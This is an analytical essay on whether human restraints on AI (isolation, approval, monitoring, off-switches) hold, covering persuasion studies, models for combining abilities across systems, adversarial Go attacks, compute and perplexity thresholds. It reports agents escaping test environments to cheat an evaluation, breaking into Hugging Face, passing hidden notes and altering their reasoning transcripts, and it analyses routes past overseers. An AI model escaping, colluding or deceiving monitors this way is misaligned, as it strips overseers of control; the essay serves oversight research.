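Persuasion may not be a single ability either. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions after talking to an AI. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. But across 15 combinations of model and type of conversation, the effect on opinions had almost no correlation (0.05) with the effect on signing.

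With 15 combinations, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, so this does not prove that the two are unrelated. A comparison of eight strategies is more informative. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinion but the worst way to get them to sign. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined all the others. The AI changed opinions mostly among people who did not yet support the cause, while the signatures it gained came mostly from people who already did. Approving an AI's request is also an action, so an AI that wanted approval might not need to win an argument if the approver was already inclined to say yes.

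### What would superhuman persuasion mean?

"Superhuman persuasion" could mean persuading better than an ordinary person, or better than the best human persuaders. It could also mean persuading an expert who knows that the AI is trying to manipulate them. Developers who include persuasion in their safety frameworks need to say which they mean, because the evidence for each is very different.

AI is already better than ordinary people at changing political opinions by text, and better than the experts that Hackenburg and colleagues recruited. They did not test experienced negotiators, salespeople or politicians, and their persuaders could not talk to people aloud, meet them or draw on an existing friendship. A four-point lead over a debating champion is also far smaller than the advantage described in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which compares superhuman persuasion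 to an adult talking a child into acting against the child's own interests.

None of these experiments tested an overseer, and shifting a stranger's opinion is weak evidence that an AI could persuade one. The participants had little reason to resist, and they lost nothing if they were wrong about housing policy. An overseer deciding whether to connect an AI to the internet can take a day to decide, ask a colleague, and have another AI check the argument. The overseer may also start out firmly opposed, and someone who moves from 5 to 18 on a 100-point scale still refuses. But in the contest with the debaters, among participants who initially opposed the position being argued, 48 per cent of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to people. The AI's advantage was only a little smaller among participants who knew more about the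 issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points).

A quiz experiment comes closer to an overseer's position, because the quiz takers earned money for correct answers and knew that the advice might be unhelpful. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 people, some to take a ten-question quiz and others to persuade the quiz takers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also acted as a persuader. The researchers paid the human persuaders for success and randomly assigned persuaders to argue for the right or the wrong answer.

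People who took the quiz alone got 70 per cent of the questions right. That fell to 62 per cent when a human argued for the wrong answer and to 55 per cent when Claude did. A second model, DeepSeek v3, was no more persuasive than humans overall, though it was better at persuading people of wrong answers. Claude's advantage over human persuaders was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about a point per question. After participants saw through one of Claude's wrong answers, they followed its advice 61 per cent of the time, down from 73 per cent. Human persuaders did not lose influence in this way. An overseer who catches an AI in one bad argument may become much harder to persuade. But these participants could check Claude's advice against general knowledge, and an overseer may have no such check on a superhuman argument about computer security.

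In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) warned some of their 3,208 American participants that chatbots can be instructed to persuade and may present one side of an issue. The warning cut the AI's effect by about half. Also telling people which way the AI would argue made no clear further difference. The warning was only a short paragraph, so a trained overseer might resist persuasion better.

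Yudkowsky played an AI trying to talk a volunteer into releasing it, to test whether a superhuman mind could take over a human one through a text-only terminal. By his account in *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he won the first three of five games and lost the last two. The games suggest that someone resolved to say no can still give way, but five games between people, with the conversations kept secret, can't show how often this would happen or how well an AI would do.

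An AI may also be able to make many attempts. If each request has a 1 per cent chance of winning improper approval and the requests are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 63 per cent. The quiz results suggest that the requests would not be independent, because a failed attempt makes the next one harder, but only if the overseer notices it.

Warnings have done less against subtler kinds of influence. In a shopping experiment, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) found that an explicit warning and "Sponsored" labels were not enough to make a chatbot's sales tactics clear to customers. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on chatbots that tell people what they want to hear. The labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how much they followed its advice, possibly because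 the influence comes from feeling understood, which a warning doesn't change. An overseer under pressure to finish a project already wants to hear that a request is safe, so an AI might get the overseer's approval without appearing to argue for anything.

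## Which abilities must an AI have before a restraint fails?

An AI that persuades an overseer to approve something harmful has defeated human approval, but that may be the only restraint it has defeated if it is still running on an isolated machine that it can't hack its way out of. Besides the AI's capability profile, overseers therefore need to know how much of each ability it takes to get past their restraints, and whether an AI needs all of those abilities or just one.

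### What each restraint depends on

Each kind of restraint works mainly because the AI isn't good enough at one particular thing.

| Restraint | Ability that chiefly threatens it | How it can fail without any skill on the AI's part |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Hacking | Someone connects the machine to a network by mistake |
| Human approval | Persuasion | Approvers get used to saying yes |
| Monitoring | Concealment | Nobody switches the monitor on |
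| Off-switch | Long-range planning | The operators depend on the system too much to use it |

Monitoring an AI helps only if what it writes and does reveals what it is trying to do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the dangers of the company's models, including misaligned aims. Its first claim about misalignment is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", but it lists as a limitation that these capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes. This limitation is hard to remove because an AI that was good at concealment might also conceal that ability.

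Operators can use an off-switch within seconds, so an AI could resist only if it had prepared in advance. It would need to be able to plan ahead and, as Yudkowsky described, to know about the switch.

These matches are rough. For example, an approver may accept a harmful change to a program because the change is too complicated to follow. In that case, the AI needed technical skill but hardly any skill at persuasion.

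### Three rules for combining abilities

Suppose that abilities are scored from 0 to 10, and that an ability becomes good enough against a particular set of restraints and the overseers who run them at 8 for hacking, 7 for persuasion and 7 for planning. These invented scores are called demands. Let *a*ᵢ be the AI's score for ability *i*, *d*ᵢ the demand and *w*ᵢ the weight of that ability. There are three simple rules for when the restraints fail.

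| Rule | The restraints fail when |
|---|---|
| Every ability is needed | *a*ᵢ ≥ *d*ᵢ for every ability |
| Any one ability is enough | *a*ᵢ ≥ *d*ᵢ for at least one ability |
| Strength makes up for weakness | Σ *w*ᵢ*a*ᵢ ≥ Σ *w*ᵢ*d*ᵢ |

An AI needs every relevant ability when restraints are layered, because after getting through a software barrier it would still have to deal with an alert operator. If each restraint blocks a separate way out, being able to defeat any one of them is enough. A strong ability can also make up for a weak one. For example, an AI that is outstanding at hacking needs less help from people, so it can manage with less skill at persuasion.

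The rules give different answers for two systems with the same average, a specialist and an all-rounder.

| | Hacking | Persuasion | Planning | Average | Demands met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demands | 8 | 7 | 7 | 7.3 | – |
| Specialist | 9 | 4 | 3 | 5.3 | hacking |
| All-rounder | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5.3 | none |

If every ability is needed, the restraints hold against both systems. If any one is enough, they fail only against the specialist. If strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another and all three have equal weight, both systems total 16 against a required 22, so the restraints hold. If the other two abilities share the remaining weight equally, the restraints fail against the specialist only when hacking has at least seven-ninths of the total weight. The all-rounder falls short on every ability, so the restraints hold against it under any weighting.

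Like the specialist, leading models in 2026 are better at hacking than at open-ended planning, but they would score higher than its 4 for persuasion.

If defeating the restraints takes every ability, a system's largest shortfall determines how close it is to succeeding. The specialist is 4 points short on planning, while the all-rounder's largest shortfall is 3 points, on hacking. The all-rounder is therefore closer, even though the specialist looks more dangerous. If each new model gained one point in every ability, the all-rounder's successors would defeat the restraints after three releases and the specialist's after four. Overseers who watched only the specialist, because it already met one requirement, would miss the line of models closer to defeating the restraints.

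Real restraints usually mix the rules. There may be several routes past them, each of which takes several abilities, and an AI gets through if it meets every demand on at least one route. Its margin is

margin = max over routes of [ min over the abilities on that route of (*a*ᵢ − *d*ᵢ) ]

and the restraints fail when the margin is zero or more. Suppose one route takes hacking of 8 and planning of 7, while another takes only persuasion of 7. The specialist's margins on the two routes are −4 and −3, so its overall margin is −3. The all-rounder's are −3 and −2, so its overall margin is −2. A system with scores of 3, 8 and 7 does worse than either of them on the hacking route, with −5, but gets through on persuasion with a point to spare.

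Adding a demand to a route can never raise an AI's margin, so overseers gain by placing restraints one behind another. They may lose all of that gain if somebody opens a way around the whole series, because a new route can raise the margin but never lower it.

### When systems pool their abilities

The system with scores of 3, 8 and 7 could also work with the specialist. If each task goes to whichever of the two is better at it, their pooled score for each ability is the higher of their separate scores:

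| | Hacking | Persuasion | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Partner | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Pooled | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Demands | 8 | 7 | 7 |

The two systems together meet all three demands, although neither does alone. An overseer who knew that every ability was needed, but tested each system separately, would wrongly conclude that the restraints would hold. The relevant abilities may therefore be the combined abilities of a group.

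Pooling makes no such difference if any one ability is enough, because a group can meet a demand only if one of its members can. It can make a difference when strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. With equal weights, the specialist's total is 16 and the partner's is 18, both below the required 22, but their pooled total is 24.

Taking the higher score for each ability can overstate what the group can do, because it assumes that the systems can communicate, know which of them is better at each task, and lose nothing when one takes over the other's work. The pooled planning score only just meets the requirement, so even a small loss would put the group below it. Overseers can also limit or monitor communication between the systems.

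The members of the group must also be good at different things. A hundred copies of the specialist still have a pooled profile of 9, 4 and 3, although they can work faster and make more attempts. Suppose that each system has an independent 50 per cent chance of meeting each of three demands. One system meets all three 12.5 per cent of the time, two systems meet them between them 42 per cent of the time, and four systems do so 82 per cent of the time. Real systems are not independent. Prunty and colleagues found that models from different companies have profiles of similar shape, so a real group would probably gain much less from pooling.

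AI agents have already worked together in an escape. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) recounts how OpenAI models got out of a test environment to cheat on an internal evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The agents had been passing notes to each other for months before. *X-Risk Weekly* (X-Risk Daily, 2026) reports that OpenAI's investigation found they had coordinated as a "collective".

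This is good evidence that agents can cooperate without their overseers noticing, but it doesn't show that each agent supplied a skill the others lacked. If the agents were copies of one model, the notes may have served mainly as a shared memory. That would still make up for a weakness, since language models don't permanently learn from new tasks.

### Do weak points protect overseers?

In Google DeepMind's paper on jaggedness, Morris and colleagues argue that weaknesses can make an AI safer. They suggest that a very uneven system may be a specialist that can't carry out a complicated plan across several fields by itself. It would still need people to fill the gaps, and those people would probably oversee it more closely. Morris and colleagues conclude that such a system is arguably less likely to escape human control than one with even abilities.

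This argument assumes that every ability is needed, as does their remark that complex catastrophic acts, such as planning a biological attack, rarely depend on one narrow skill. They treat a rise in an AI's floor, the level of its weakest abilities, as a warning sign because a system without serious weaknesses may be able to carry out such a plan. A fall in the jaggedness index caused by disappearing weaknesses could then be bad news for overseers.

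Morris and colleagues say that researchers still have to test how jaggedness relates to real risks. They also describe a danger peculiar to specialized systems. A system with superhuman skill in one field but little grasp of context might pursue a narrow goal without anticipating the consequences. People could also misuse such a system.

An AI's dependence on people protects its overseers only if they control which people it can reach. Otherwise, it might get help from a customer who doesn't know what the help is for, or from an outsider who wants the system to escape. A person who did the specialist's planning would be as useful to it as the AI partner in the pooling example.

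A recent judgement about real models also relies heavily on the weak-points argument. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training.

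Besides missing abilities, Anthropic relies on the arguments that severe misalignment is unlikely and that the company would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model did have harmful aims. The company thinks it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. If a model did, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent catastrophic harm.

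The METR review was fairly light. The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of its report, and the company could veto publication. It made no redactions, however, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their agreement that the risk was low therefore supports Anthropic's safety measures less than it first appears to.

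Evaluators have a practical reason to rely on an AI's missing abilities. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests. Evaluators can at least give a model a hard task and see whether it fails, though it might fail on purpose, which Anthropic's report treats as a separate danger.

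A restraint that works only because an AI lacks certain abilities weakens as models improve. Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks doubled every 3.6 months. If that rate continued, time horizons would have become about two and a half times as long between mid-July and early December. They also say that the abilities involved in AI research are getting harder to measure, so overseers may not notice when a model no longer has a weakness.

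Measurement may already have lagged behind in one area, the danger of AI speeding up its own development. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), evaluators with much more access to the company's data agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

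### Can strengths replace missing skills?

The opposite argument is that an AI's strongest abilities may be enough, because it can use them in place of skills it lacks. When chess programs first beat the world's best players, grandmasters probably still had a better feel for a position, but the programs won because they could search through so many continuations. Similarly, an AI with poor judgement about which research ideas to pursue might try every promising idea at once and keep whatever worked. If so, it is a mistake to test a restraint by checking whether the AI has every skill a person would need to get past it.

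Strengths can replace other skills to different degrees, and the family of averages that Fourati applied to GPT-5 gives a way to describe this. Divide each of the AI's scores by the corresponding demand, so that *r*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ / *d*ᵢ, and suppose that the restraints fail when

((*r*₁ᵖ + … + *r*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*) ≥ 1

As *p* approaches negative infinity, the AI needs every ability, and as *p* approaches positive infinity, any one ability is enough. In between, strengths can partly make up for weaknesses, more easily the higher *p* is.

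The specialist's ratios are 1.13 for hacking, 0.57 for persuasion and 0.43 for planning. It gets past the restraint only if *p* is above about 9.3, where the rule is close to one in which any single ability is enough. Its hacking score exceeds the demand by too little to make up for much of the shortfall in the other two. If *p* were 1, that score would have to be twice the demand to make up for them.

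Chess programs had a lead of that kind because they examined far more positions than any grandmaster could. The size of an AI's peaks therefore matters a good deal, and the clipped profiles that Morris and colleagues propose would hide it.

Chess is also a favourable case for the argument because both players can see the whole board, the rules never change, and a program can try out millions of moves in its calculations without making any of them. A restraint may have none of these features. An AI that doesn't know where a backup copy of its records is won't find out by being better at mathematics. If overseers punish failure, the AI can't replace planning with a long series of attempts.

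Suppose that each attempt to get past a restraint has a chance *s* of succeeding, and that overseers notice a failed attempt with probability *c* and then stop the system for good. If the system keeps trying until it succeeds or they stop it, its chance of getting through is

*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*c*)

If nobody is watching, a system with a 5 per cent chance of success per attempt has a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. If overseers notice half of the failures and stop the system the first time they notice one, its chance is less than 10 per cent, however many attempts it plans to make. Both figures hold only if the attempts are independent, and in practice a system might learn from failures that nobody noticed. Overseers therefore have some influence over whether an AI can succeed through repeated attempts. If a failure is likely to get the AI stopped, it has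 to plan instead, and an AI that is weak at planning is then less likely to succeed.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

Go programs support both arguments. They became much stronger than any person despite a flaw that would seem to make this impossible, so they did not need every skill people would expect. But people who knew about the flaw could use it to beat them.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tried to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Programs like KataGo learn by playing against themselves. The researchers instead trained an attacking program against a fixed copy of KataGo. They could enter any position into that copy and see how it would respond, but they did not use its internal settings. They started with weaker versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones whenever the attacker won often enough.

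The first attacker won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search, or without looking ahead. Training the attacker took 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points.

The researchers then repaired this flaw by adding a rule that prevented KataGo from passing until doing so could no longer change the result. They trained another attacker against the repaired version, and it exploited a different flaw by luring KataGo into losing a large ring-shaped group of stones. The attacker won all 1,048 games against the repaired KataGo playing without search, and 95.7 per cent of games when KataGo searched enough to be much stronger than the best human players. It also won 72 per cent of games against the original KataGo searching ten million positions per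 move.

More thinking time did not remove the flaw. Wang and colleagues also tested versions of KataGo that had trained against this kind of attack, and the core weakness remained. In the paper, adding a rule fixed one flaw but left another, which retraining did not reliably fix.

Professionals lose to KataGo and KataGo loses to the attackers, but the attackers are poor at Go and lose to most amateurs. No scale of Go strength can account for all three results, just as no scale could rank the three AIs that beat one another in a circle under majority voting. The ring strategy was also simple enough for human experts to learn, and they used it without computer help to consistently beat KataGo and other superhuman Go programs.

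Human experts beat a Go AI that had surpassed them because they knew about a weakness and could steer the game towards it. Overseers could in principle do the same, for example by designing a restraint around something the AI reliably gets wrong. Developers would also have the kind of access that made the Go attack possible, since they can run a copy of their own model as often as they like.

But a restrained AI could be harder to exploit than KataGo, which did not learn from its defeats and had to play whatever game its opponent steered it into. An AI trying to get past its restraints might avoid the tasks it was bad at, and a later version might have learned about the weakness from published research. If a new model no longer had the flaw, a restraint that relied on it might no longer work, even if it had worked in every earlier test.

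### Overseers have weak points too

The Go result is also a reason for caution about the AI systems that overseers use as monitors, because a monitor can be excellent on average and still have an exploitable flaw. The overseers' combined abilities are uneven, and a restrained AI needs little ability to get past them in the areas where they are weak.

A restraint can fail without the AI needing any ability to defeat it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when Claude models got into other organisations' real systems during hacking tests. The models' instructions said that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the open internet. They needed hacking skill to get into the other organisations' systems, but not to reach the internet.

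According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company later told Congress in a letter that the misconfiguration explained this better than misaligned goals did, but critics objected and it walked back that position. The disagreement matters more for judging the models' training than for judging the isolation, which should have worked whatever the models' goals were.

The search for these incidents shows how uneven AI helpers can be. Anthropic first used AI to search about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents. That search missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic found the fourth incident in August, about seven months after it happened, following work to assemble material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged.

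At one minute per transcript, a person would need more than 150,000 hours to review that many. AI therefore lets overseers review far more transcripts than people could alone. It is less clear how much the larger search would miss. It found the four known incidents again and no others as serious, but a search that missed half of all such incidents would still have about a 6 per cent chance of finding all four.

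Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, has a lower opinion of these tools. Gioino reports that Chan told a press briefing that the AI tools investigators used to review the agents' records after incidents like the one at Hugging Face were "super, super unreliable", but he gave no error rate. His colleague Sam Manning said that the agents in that incident had tried to alter the transcripts of their own reasoning. Both accounts could be right, because finding a web address in a transcript is much easier than working out what an agent was trying to do, especially if the agent has changed the record.

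Some monitoring is also weaker than outsiders can tell. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was worse than the public evidence suggested. In other cases the restraint was off. Gioino reports that OpenAI deliberately left safeguards off during the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and that its monitoring did not flag what the agents were doing.

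Overseers can raise the demands as well as lower them, as Sotala's point about defences implies. Which demand is best to raise depends on the AI's profile. Suppose that every ability is needed, that each release adds one point to every score, and that overseers can raise only one demand, by two points. This table shows how many releases it would take to meet all three demands.

| Demand raised | Specialist | All-rounder | Specialist and partner |
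|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Hacking, from 8 to 10 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Persuasion, from 7 to 9 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Planning, from 7 to 9 | 6 | 3 | 2 |

A stronger software barrier would restrain the all-rounder for two more releases. It would not restrain the specialist any longer, because the specialist would be able to hack through it long before it could plan well enough to defeat the restraints. Making the restraints harder to plan around would delay the specialist but not the all-rounder. The two have the same average score, so overseers who knew only that average could not tell which improvement to choose.

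## Should safety limits rest on one number or several?

In their published safety frameworks, the leading developers set separate thresholds for separate dangerous abilities rather than relying on an average score, so a model can cross one threshold while staying well below the others. Lawmakers have often preferred a single number, such as the amount of computing used in training. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed another single measure, based on how well a model predicts text.

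### The developers' thresholds

A framework names the abilities that would make a model too risky without better safeguards. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, one common example is the ability to help people with basic technical training create and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A developer can test for this by having novices work through a simulation of the main steps, some with the model and some without. If 10 per cent succeed without the model and 25 per cent with it, the model has raised the success rate by 15 percentage points. The developer still has to decide how large an increase is too risky without better safeguards.

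OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in the version of April 2025, has two levels in each of three categories.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps novices make known weapons | Helps experts make a dangerous new one, or makes one without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Devises and carries out new attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
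| Self-improvement | Gives every researcher the equivalent of a capable mid-career engineer | Fully automates AI research |

A model that reaches High in any category needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases it. At Critical, it also needs them during development, because a model that dangerous could do harm inside the company.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as of September 2025, sets "critical capability levels" for weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation and AI research. It also has a more tentative approach to models that might undermine human control. DeepMind runs tests meant to warn it before a model reaches a level. Once a model reaches one, the company tightens security around it and reviews a written argument that the model is safe to release.

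Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The policy covers chemical and biological weapons, automated research, and models in a position to commit serious sabotage. Earlier versions required a fixed package of safeguards once a model crossed a threshold. Anthropic first applied a stricter package to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold. The 2026 version relies more on published risk reports, in which the company argues that the remaining danger is acceptable, and drops a commitment to stop training unilaterally if safeguards fell behind.

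AISI's tests of the Astra models show why separate thresholds can be useful. In December 2026 the institute said its results on simulated networks supported OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. That rating doesn't depend on the models' abilities in biology, or in office work, where GPT-6.2 Astra still fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its staff.

### Does persuasion need a threshold?

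OpenAI's original framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion alongside hacking and weapons. The company dropped persuasion in April 2025 and said it would instead address that risk through its rules for how models behave, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The revised framework covers only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe and new, and whose harm is either immediate or impossible to undo.

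Five months later, by contrast, DeepMind added harmful manipulation. It was concerned that people could misuse a highly manipulative model to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale. In its 2024 policy, Anthropic acknowledged the risk but said persuasion was not yet understood well enough to include.

The companies could have read the same experiments and still disagreed, because they wanted thresholds to do different things. OpenAI's test of immediate or irreversible harm suits a bioweapon better than a campaign of political messages, whose effects on opinion mostly fade within months. But a model could persuade the person who approves its actions in a single conversation, and if that person connects an isolated system to the internet, the effect may be impossible to undo. DeepMind's threshold isn't designed for that case either,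 since it concerns people misusing a model rather than a model persuading its overseers.

Companies therefore decide which dangers get a threshold based partly on how they define each danger and whether they think they can measure it. For example, Anthropic's 2024 policy had no formal threshold for hacking, although it committed the company to keep assessing that ability. An AI can be well below every threshold and still be dangerous because of an ability the thresholds don't cover.

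### A limit on computing power

The European Union's AI Act uses a single number to presume which general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". It covers any model that took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps, to train. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The threshold isn't strict, because a developer can argue that its model doesn't belong in this group, and the Commission can add models that used less computing.

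A developer can estimate the total before training starts. For a standard language model, a common approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where tokens are the words or pieces of words that the model trains on. A model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would need about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It would be above the European threshold but far below the 10²⁶ in California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI passed in 2025.

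The number determines which models need scrutiny, but a separate list sets out which risks to look for. Developers who follow the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025 to help them comply, must assess four risks: weapons, loss of control, hacking and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others. OpenAI signed the code three months after dropping persuasion from its own framework. The code's description of manipulation includes targeting high-stakes decision-makers, which might cover an overseer with the power to release a model.

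Computing power is becoming a worse guide to capability. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had been trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that had advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and said that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10²⁵, a change McCandlish expects to affect his company more than most.

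A lower threshold would help for a while. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today could be matched with 10²⁵ in about two years. Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold, which would cover more and more developers of harmless models.

The disclosure also worries people who hope to enforce international agreements by monitoring large computing clusters. In the forum post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) fears that unmonitored computing may soon be enough for dangerous work, if it isn't already. A reply points out that McCandlish was talking about most of the year's Claude models, not all, so the strongest could have used more than 10²⁶.

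Caputo had already warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) that laws in several jurisdictions assumed that capability came mainly from larger pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. He thought progress from pretraining might be stalling as companies turned to models that reason at length before answering. That progress has since sped up again, but he was right that capability could grow in other ways.

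### How perplexity works

OpenAI's proposal measures the result of pretraining instead of the computing used for it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes most AI techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence a model gains from being trained to compress, or equivalently to predict, a very large body of data. He argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it in shared safety standards.

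To calculate perplexity, a tester gives the model a text it hasn't seen and records the probability it assigned to each word before the word appeared. If there are *N* words with probabilities *p*₁, …, *p*_N, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_N)^(−1/*N*)

Suppose a model gives three successive words probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. A model that chose among four equally likely words every time would get the same result. Lower is better, and a model that predicted every word with certainty would have a perplexity of 1.

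Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity or loss. In the example it is ln 4, or about 1.39. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and reports that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. The company expects further transformative abilities between about 0.70 and 0.68. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 had a perplexity of about 2.7 and the model at 0.76 had one of about 2.1.

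A large difference in ability can produce only a small change in loss, because loss is an average over every word and most words are easy to predict. If one word in a hundred is the crucial step in an argument, and a better model raises the probability of that word from 0.01 to 0.5 while predicting the other 99 exactly as before, the loss falls by ln 50 divided by 100, or about 0.04. Slightly better guesses at punctuation could produce the same drop.

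OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on text from its own code, which it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, finds that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the earlier pace but less than five months at the later one, which leaves little time to negotiate a limit.

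That rate depends on a few recent models, and part of the pattern could come from the measurements. Perplexity depends partly on the tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces a model predicts. If a model gives a passage a total probability of 1/64, the perplexity is 4 when the tokenizer cuts the passage into three pieces and 8 when it cuts it into two, although the model predicts the passage equally well. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Averaging over characters instead of tokens would solve this problem, but developers would also need to agree on which text to test.

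### The limit that Altman and Brockman propose

On 30 November, eight days after Pachocki's post, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made perplexity part of a political proposal. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed people, and to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports that they call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ" and would make the first limit depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

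They would keep limits even if researchers solved the problem of giving AI the right goals, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They also argue that a cautious company needs shared rules so that it doesn't fall behind. OpenAI says that pausing work on its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped a test environment, put it at a real disadvantage against competitors.

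The proposal has large gaps. Constantin points out that it doesn't give a figure for the first limit, name anyone to check that companies comply, or set out what happens if one doesn't. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on learning technology, called OpenAI's post a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a fair description of the present text, under which no model would have to stop, but it is too harsh on the principle, since a requirement to demonstrate safeguards could stop a company that failed to do so.

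Perplexity also fits badly with a limit "relative to people". Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were worse at predicting the next word than even fairly small language models. By this measure, AI overtook its overseers years ago, when it posed no danger to any restraint. A perplexity limit would therefore have to rest on what models at each level prove able to do, which nobody has been good at predicting. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Yudkowsky as saying that no one on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale.

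### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December by publishing the company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool and welcomes shared measures, but sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

His main objection is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Faisal (2026) gives the figures in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

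| | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on capability. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet similarly scored 130, 133 and 140 at nearly the same loss. On OpenAI's chart, pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A company could have stayed within a loss limit throughout that period while its models went from answering questions to carrying out long programming tasks.

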